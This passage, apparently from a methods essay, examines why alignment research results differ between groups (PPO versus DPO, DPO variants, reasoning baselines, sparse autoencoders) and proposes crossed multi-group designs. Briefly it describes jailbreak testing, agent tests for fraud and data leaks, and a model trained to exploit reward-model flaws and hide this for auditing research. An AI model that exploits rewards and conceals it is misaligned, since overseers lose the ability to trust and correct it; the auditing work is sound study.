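Using the same preference data, one team found PPO ahead, one found a tie and one found DPO ahead. Chance could account for some of this, since the last row is based on 200 prompts and a gap of ten points is only about two standard errors. We can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each team's skill or habits, because the teams also differed in their starting models, their measures of performance and their versions of DPO.

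The ranking of PPO and DPO therefore reversed between groups, and on one task tuning alone reversed it. DPO did better when its inventors tested it than when two outside teams did. But on the inventors' own Reddit task, the third outside team found DPO ahead by eight points, while the inventors had found it ahead by four, though the two teams compared the summaries with different baselines.

A review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), attributes the conflict to the coverage of the preference data. According to the review, DPO should win when the data are diverse, and PPO should win when the model needs to explore answers missing from the data. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' small example, but the reviewers already knew the results they were explaining. Predicting the winner on new data before running the comparison would be a better test.

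### Twenty versions of one method

DPO has many variants, most of which change its formula, and the paper that introduces a variant usually reports an improvement. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven related methods, none of which they had developed. They tuned all eight over a common range, with at least six values of β and four learning rates, and many of the reported advantages disappeared. On Reddit summaries, seven of the methods had win rates between 90% and 93%, and the eighth had 87%.

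How one of the methods, ORPO, ranked against DPO depended on the training recipe. ORPO's inventors combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did the same, the model won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers from two models. DPO won 23.4%. When they split ORPO's training into two stages, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO. Outsiders thus got a better result by changing the inventors' recipe, which is the opposite of what one would expect if only inventors knew how to run their method well.

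One difference between the methods did remain. Some of them, including DPO, train the model to widen the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Others raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, all four gap-widening methods beat all four of the others on both benchmarks. If the eight methods had been assigned to the two groups at random, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70. The same pattern appeared with a model from a different company, but not clearly with a smaller model.

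Li tested 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on school mathematics, using each version to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times. None was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple tests. One, SimPO, was significantly worse, scoring 38% against the original's 50%.

SimPO's rank then depended on the size of the model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in Li's main comparison:

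| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

The order of these three methods is completely reversed. Li attributes this to model size, but the scoring rule also matters. The strict rule counted an answer only if it was in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning lost 3.9 points because correct answers were in the wrong format, whereas SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under a more lenient one. Under the lenient rule, SimPO would get about 81% and supervised fine-tuning about 80%, so most of the 9-point gap between them comes from how the answers were scored.

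SimPO's lead over DPO at that size is also uncertain. Li found that a bug had made supposedly different training runs identical. Li repeated the experiments with the bug fixed at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but apparently not at 7 billion. Without that repeat, there is no good estimate of how much the larger models' scores vary by chance.

Using identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. Li lists a single value of β, 0.1, but DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the words in an answer, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per word. For a long answer, the same β therefore gives SimPO a much weaker training signal. This could have hurt SimPO's results in the smaller model, but it doesn't explain why SimPO did so well in the larger one. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose β separately for each method, and SimPO ranked at or near the top for two of their models.

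*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most users, but someone who had seen only Li's results for small models would avoid it.

### Gains that depend on how one measures the baseline

Researchers have also re-tested claims about reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. This training aims to make models more capable, not to align them, but the lesson should carry over because both fields use related algorithms and judge a training method by how much it improves on the starting model. If the starting model's score is wrong, the measured improvement will be wrong too. Such an error may be easier to notice in mathematics, where problems have correct answers, than when the score is an AI judge's opinion of which reply is more helpful.

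Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published models on the same hardware and software, with the best settings they could find for each. Several teams had started from R1-Distill, a small model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved over ten runs on AIME, an American mathematics competition:

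| Model | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. They also concluded that STILL-3 wasn't significantly better than its starting model, that FastCuRL's gains didn't carry over well to the newer problems, and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

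They may be too strict about some of these models. They argue, in part, that the gains fall within the range of scores that R1-Distill gets in individual runs. Those scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the average of ten runs has a standard error of only about 1.5. STILL-3's gain of 6 points on the 2024 problems is therefore hard to attribute to random variation between runs. Its gain of under 2 points on the 2025 problems could easily be chance, which supports their broader concern that these methods overfit to familiar benchmarks.

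Small details of the test can produce differences as large as the claimed gains. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Switching testing programs left R1-Distill at 26.6% but lowered another model, S1.1-7B, from 22.2% to 17.7%, which doubled the gap between them.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its official score or its score in other standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the apparent improvement was a decline, because the trained model scored worse than the starting model did when tested properly. Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

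Li's results show how a baseline can be far too low. One starting model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 62.9% of the problems under the lenient scoring rule but only 10.7% under the strict one. A training method that taught it only the answer format could raise its strict score by about 50 points. Researchers might then report a large improvement in reasoning, when a clearer prompt might have raised the score by a similar amount.

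In this case, the proposing teams usually reported better results than outsiders found. The main causes were poorly measured baselines and too few test problems or repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found mostly that gains shrank, while Chandak and colleagues also found that some comparisons reversed. Neither analysis shows that the original teams wanted their baselines to look bad. But a team has little reason to look for a mistake when a baseline scores low, just as it has little reason to look for bugs that favour its own method.

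Some of the most surprising claims in this field, such as that inaccurate rewards or a single training example can be enough to improve a model, may be true only for certain models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting results to how well the starting model already suits the task. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the algorithm matters too. They tested algorithms on a choice between two equally good actions, where there was nothing to learn. One standard algorithm behaved as expected, but another, GRPO, favoured whichever action was already more likely. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same claim because they habitually use different models or algorithms, even if neither makes a mistake.

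### Reading and steering a model's internals

The third case concerns tools for looking inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as anger. Researchers could then detect anger in a text by checking whether the feature is active, or make the model write angrily by strengthening it.

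Early results were encouraging. Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that a single anger feature steered an older model, GPT-2 XL, better than an existing technique, although their results for a wedding feature were mixed. But few studies properly compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that earlier positive results on practical tasks each examined a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, most studies used indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

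Broader tests were less favourable. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested concept detection and found that autoencoders did better on some data sets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did poorly at recognising harmful intent in kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on, and the team decided to give this research lower priority. This is stronger evidence than a negative result from a sceptical team, because these researchers had put work into the technique and had good reason to want it to succeed.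 It is only partly independent of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, because the two projects share researchers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* understated how well autoencoders perform. (This is not the Jørgensen who reviewed effort estimation.) An autoencoder has many features, and someone has to decide which one represents the concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to select and name the features, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's LoRA reference, which steers a model by training a small number of additional weights.

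So the technique's rank can depend on how hard a team works to find the right feature, much as a classifier's rank can depend on tuning. But the improved version also uses the labels as extra information, which makes it partly a new method, and a fair comparison would give its rivals the same labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also have an interest in the result because the selection procedure is their own. If other groups got the same scores with it, the case against *AxBench*'s ranking would be much stronger.

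Teams can also differ in how they measure a feature's effect. A common test removes a feature at one point in a text and checks how much the model's predictions change. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the change at that point with the change three positions later. The later effect was 38% as large as the immediate one for features in an early layer of the model, but only 2% as large for features near the end of the model.

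This could reverse a ranking. Suppose the immediate effect of a late feature is 1.0 and that of an early feature is 0.5. Three positions later, the late feature's effect would be about 0.02 and the early feature's about 0.19. A team that measured immediate effects would call the late feature twice as important, while a team that measured effects three positions later would call the early feature about nine times as important.

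Sparse autoencoders therefore looked promising in early examples, then lost to simple methods, and then performed about as well as a strong reference in one later study. Advocates of a particular version have tended to report the better results, but the DeepMind team is a clear exception. Some evidence also suggests that the problem is not only the choice of baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but this result doesn't depend on how well anybody tuned a competing method.

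### Findings that several groups reproduced

Some findings hold across groups. The three teams that trained on Anthropic's conversations disagreed about whether PPO or DPO was better, but all three found that both methods improved on the starting model. Because they used different models and measures, a single mistake is unlikely to explain all of this agreement. However, the average score in Ivison and colleagues' experiments rose by only about one point, and preference training doesn't help with everything. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with DPO solved none of the hardest programming problems.

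Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models also performed well when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models from several teams. The fine-tuned models generally beat their starting models by a clear margin. OpenThinker, for example, solved 30.5% of the 2024 AIME problems and 26.0% of the 2025 ones, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Reinforcement learning also worked in some cases, particularly when it started from a model without much earlier training. Open Reasoner Zero beat the developer's own instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of six benchmarks.

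Several groups have found that the choice of preference data greatly affects results. Ivison and colleagues improved some skills by up to 8 points with better data, and Xu and colleagues made DPO much safer by removing unhelpful pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) varied only the data used in DPO training and found that a smaller, carefully selected mixture outperformed larger individual data sets. The researchers designed that mixture themselves, so an outside group needs to test the size of its advantage, but other groups' work also supports the general finding.

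*AxBench* and the DeepMind team found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders on two quite different tasks, steering and detection. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply challenges only the steering result.

Gorbatovski et al. and Li both conclude that changing DPO's formula brings little reliable benefit. They worked separately, with different models and tasks, and neither was promoting a new variant. Their agreement is limited evidence against a modest improvement, however, because both experiments may have been too small to detect one. ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO in both main comparisons, with 20.9% against 19.0% on one benchmark with the 8-billion-parameter model and 53.9% against 49.8% in Li's test of 20 versions. Neither difference was statistically convincing, but a real advantage of a few points is still possible.

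## How could a research-group effect in alignment be measured and reduced?

Repeating the 2014 analysis on published alignment results would probably tell us little. That analysis was possible only because many groups had used the same data and Shepperd and colleagues could convert every result to MCC.

Alignment papers rarely offer either advantage. The group usually chooses the base model (the model it starts training from), the training data, the computing budget and the grader (the person or AI model that scores the answers). A company may also experiment on models that nobody outside it can train. If a group nearly always uses the same base model and grader, the factors overlap even more than they did in defect prediction. No formula can convert one team's win rate over a base model into another team's rating from a reward model.

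### Every group runs every method

A crossed design avoids the overlap. Several groups each apply the same methods to the same open models (models that anyone can download) and the same data sets, and one grader scores all the results. For a single base model, each score is then

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + \text{method} + \text{group} + \text{data set} + (\text{group} \times \text{method}) + \text{error}$$

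As in the earlier two-group example, only the group-by-method interaction can make groups rank the methods differently. The error is the variation between repeated runs by the same group, so each group must run each method more than once. If a method might suit some data sets better than others, the organisers can add a term for that.

The groups should tune the methods and write their code as they normally would. If the organisers fixed those choices as well, every group would run nearly the same program, and their agreement would be weak evidence about ordinary research.

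Here is an invented example with four groups and three methods. Each number is the percentage of test prompts that a trained model answers safely, averaged over the same data sets and enough runs to make the error negligible:

| | Method X | Method Y | Method Z | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 83 | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| Group B | 75 | 69 | 72 | 72 |
| Group C | 69 | 71 | 64 | 68 |
| Group D | 61 | 63 | 62 | 62 |
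| Method average | 72 | 70 | 68 | 70 |

Group A's average is 8 points above the overall mean and method X's is 2 points above it, so without an interaction A would score 80 with X. It scores 83, and the extra 3 points are the interaction for that cell. Doing this for all 12 cells and squaring the results gives:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
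| Group | 408 | 3 | 136 | 82.3% |
| Method | 32 | 2 | 16 | 6.5% |
| Group × method | 56 | 6 | 9.3 | 11.3% |

The relevant figure for choosing a method is the ratio of the method's mean square to the interaction's, not the 82%. Here that ratio is 16/9.3, or about 1.7. If the three methods were equally good on average across all groups, a ratio at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

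The same problem shows up in the individual comparisons. X beats Y by 6 points in groups A and B but loses by 2 points in groups C and D. X's average advantage is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.6 between groups. If other groups vary in the same way, a fifth group would have only about a two-in-three chance of finding X ahead.

### Why more runs don't help

Suppose repeated runs within one group have a standard deviation of 2 points. If group A runs X and Y 100 times each, it will estimate X's advantage at about 6 points, give or take 0.6. Group C can do the same and find, just as precisely, that X is 2 points worse. Each group's estimate is right for its own way of working but doesn't show what other groups would find.

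For $n$ groups that each run every method $r$ times, the variance of the average advantage is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{r}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the advantage between groups (4.6 here) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs (2 here). Increasing $r$ shrinks only the part that comes from $\sigma$, while increasing $n$ shrinks everything:

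| Groups | Runs of each method per group | Standard error of X's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.1 |

The last three rows use the same total number of runs. Even 20 groups probably wouldn't be quite enough to show that a 2-point average advantage isn't due to chance, and few alignment experiments could recruit that many.

But four groups are enough to reveal a large interaction, and finding its cause may then be more useful than recruiting sixteen more groups. Perhaps A and B tuned X for longer than C and D did. The organisers could run a second round in which every group follows an agreed tuning procedure. If the interaction shrinks, differences in tuning were part of the cause.

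### Three institutes test one model

Nobody seems to have run this design on alignment techniques. The closest thing to its two rounds is a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore government institutes used the same tests to measure the capabilities, but not the alignment, of one open model, Llama 3.1 405B.

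| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their results differed by up to 6.5 points. After sharing their code and logs, they traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and in the maximum answer length. Once they corrected for these differences, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

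The gap in reading comprehension was deliberate. The UK and Singapore institutes gave the model basic instructions, while the US institute had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. With the same model and questions, the US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. In a paper comparing two training methods, a gap that size would look like a substantial improvement.

Because the institutes tested only one model, the pilot shows a group effect but can't show an interaction. But the same faults could easily cause an interaction. For example, a limit on answer length would do more harm to a method that trains models to reason at length than to one that trains them to answer briefly.

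*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, which tested AI agents. In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australian and EU institutes gave 119 hacking puzzles to two open models, E and F. The institutes agreed on a common set-up, and then each varied different settings, such as the prompt or the tools.

Several details of the set-up affected the two models unequally. In one of the two puzzle sets, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute with a better-maintained environment might therefore have measured a different gap between the models.

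Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model much like the one above, with an interaction between the AI model and one of the settings. But they did not include a term for the institute that ran the test, so their analysis can't show whether institutes using the same set-up got the same results. If more than one institute ran the common set-up on the same puzzles, adding that term would be an easy way to find out.

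Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private data. Two AI judges and human annotators graded the same behaviour. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Two groups with different graders could therefore disagree about an agent's safety even if they had identical records of what it did.

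### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other company's public models. OpenAI (2025) warns that its half of the exercise isn't an exact comparison, and the details it reports show two biases in opposite directions.

For one test, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions. OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Anthropic's models. This put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because nobody had searched for weaknesses that Anthropic's models may have. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better on this test than OpenAI's o3.

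Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An automatic grader scored the two Claude models slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which often marked tactful refusals as compliance and did so more with the Claude models. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria to apply equally to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure.

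Each company used its own tests, so the exercise can't separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the test. Separating them would require both companies to run the same test on the same models. Even so, VentureBeat reports that both found reasoning models more resistant to misuse than ordinary chat models. This agreement is more convincing because the tests were different.

No second round seems to have followed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the companies came close to an agreement. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds, second-hand, that they reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons. According to Ehsan, likely obstacles include revealing a model's weaknesses to a rival and the greater legal liability a company may face if it releases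 a model after a rival's written warning.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside testers publish because they worried about trade secrets. If a company can hold back unwelcome results, the published ones may agree with each other more than the full set would. Any joint study of private models should settle publication rights before anyone sees a score. Open models avoid this problem, which is a good reason to start with them.

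### Shared models, software and tasks

Much of the material for a crossed experiment already exists. The preference data and base models from the comparisons of PPO and DPO are public, and so are testing programs such as Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, which Singapore used. Anthropic has released Petri, which uses AI agents to create situations that test another model's behaviour. Shared software removes some accidental differences between groups, but it also exposes every group that uses it to the same bugs.

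Researchers have also built a shared test case for auditing, which means investigating whether a model has goals its developers didn't intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in training and to hide this. Four teams then tried to discover its objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data.

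Two auditing techniques did worse on the new model. In the original study, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an AI assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique only 100 times. A technique that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts, so its failure could easily be chance. Chance does not plausibly explain the failure of the technique with the 11.4% rate. But the base model and parts of the training changed along with the team, and Marks and Treutlein worked on both studies. Now that the model is public, several independent groups could apply the same techniques to it, which would remove the differences in model and training.

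*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the closest thing to a many-team experiment in alignment. In it, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise training methods against failures such as deception and flattery. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same benchmarks, and their best methods outperformed the researchers' methods.

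Everyone in this experiment proposed their own methods, so the experiment can't separate the researcher's effect from the method's. To fix this, each researcher or agent could also run the same three existing methods. Using agents would make 20 "groups" practical, because each of their training runs took only about half an hour on one processor. But agents built on one language model probably share many habits, so the interaction between group and method may be smaller for them than for human teams.

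### Giving each method a fair chance

Uneven tuning can reverse a ranking, so one remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. That could mean equal runs, equal coverage of the possible settings, or equal computing time. Suppose method X has two settings, method Y has four, and the researcher wants to try three values of each setting. Covering every combination takes 9 runs for X and 81 for Y. If both get nine runs, the researcher tests every combination for X but only a ninth of those for Y. Equal computing time leads to a different split again, because a PPO run usually takes more compute than a DPO run.

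No single number of tuning runs is fair for every purpose, so a joint study should report each method's best score after several, for example 3, 9, 27 and 81. A developer who can do only nine runs may then prefer X even if Y scores higher after more. To avoid rewarding lucky runs, the groups should choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure the score on another.

Software researchers also proposed that advocates of a method should run it themselves. In a crossed study, the advocates could instead write a recipe for every group to follow. Each group would run the recipe alongside a version of the method it tuned itself. If the recipe works only for the advocates, they probably know something they haven't written down. Outsiders may also improve on the recipe, as happened with ORPO. This approach is limited because advocates of a new method have more reason to prepare a careful recipe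 than anyone has for an old baseline.

Blinding is fairly easy when the results are written answers. A coordinator can give the trained models code names, so neither the graders nor the analysts know which method produced an answer. But some methods may give their answers a recognisable style, and blinding at this stage can't undo uneven tuning.

In auditing, it also matters who knows the hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside their model that appears when the model exploits a flaw. But they knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the pattern would have helped a team that didn't.

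After their 2024 pilot, the institutes suggested registering experiments in advance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from their network, now called NAAIMES, calls preregistration best practice and describes it as having the experiments and a draft report approved before testing starts. For a crossed study, the plan should name the methods, the budgets and the comparison that will decide the ranking. The inventors of a new method would have to freeze one version of it.

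The groups should also use several data sets, because the ranking of PPO and DPO depended on the skill tested. This is the most expensive of these practices, since two extra data sets triple the number of training runs. If money is short, the formula above implies that adding groups is better than adding repeats, as long as each group runs every method at least twice.

### Fixed rules, new models and familiar tests

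A fixed protocol can favour one method even when it applies the same settings to all of them. The institutes' third exercise gives an example involving temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved about 68% of one set of puzzles and Model F about 57%. When the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little. (The summary at the end of that section swaps the two models.) Model F was therefore probably ahead at 1.15, so requiring every model to run at that temperature would probably have put Model F first.

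NAAIMES sensibly suggests keeping the scoring identical but letting the prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The same division would suit training methods. However, its guidance is mainly about capability tests and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, which alignment researchers often want to know.

Another objection is that models change faster than joint studies finish. But the 2024 pilot took only about two months, and much alignment research uses small models that are quick to train. A ranking from small models may not hold for larger ones, as SimPO's results showed. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some reason for optimism but doesn't show that the methods' ranking stayed the same.

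A joint study also measures how much groups disagree. That may change more slowly than the ranking, because researchers' habits of tuning and grading don't disappear when a new model comes out. This remains a guess until someone repeats the same crossed experiment on a later generation of models.

Finally, groups that share a benchmark may all overfit to it. They could then agree on a ranking that fails on new prompts, and the crossed design wouldn't reveal the mistake. NAAIMES recommends choosing settings on one part of the data and reporting results on another, and notes that keeping test questions private reduces the risk. A coordinator who isn't involved in training could withhold the test questions until every group has submitted its models.

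Even an unseen test cannot distinguish between methods if it is too easy. After the correction, all three institutes in the pilot scored between 94% and 97% on school mathematics. If two training methods both scored that high, the groups would agree that the methods performed about equally, even if one was much better on harder problems.
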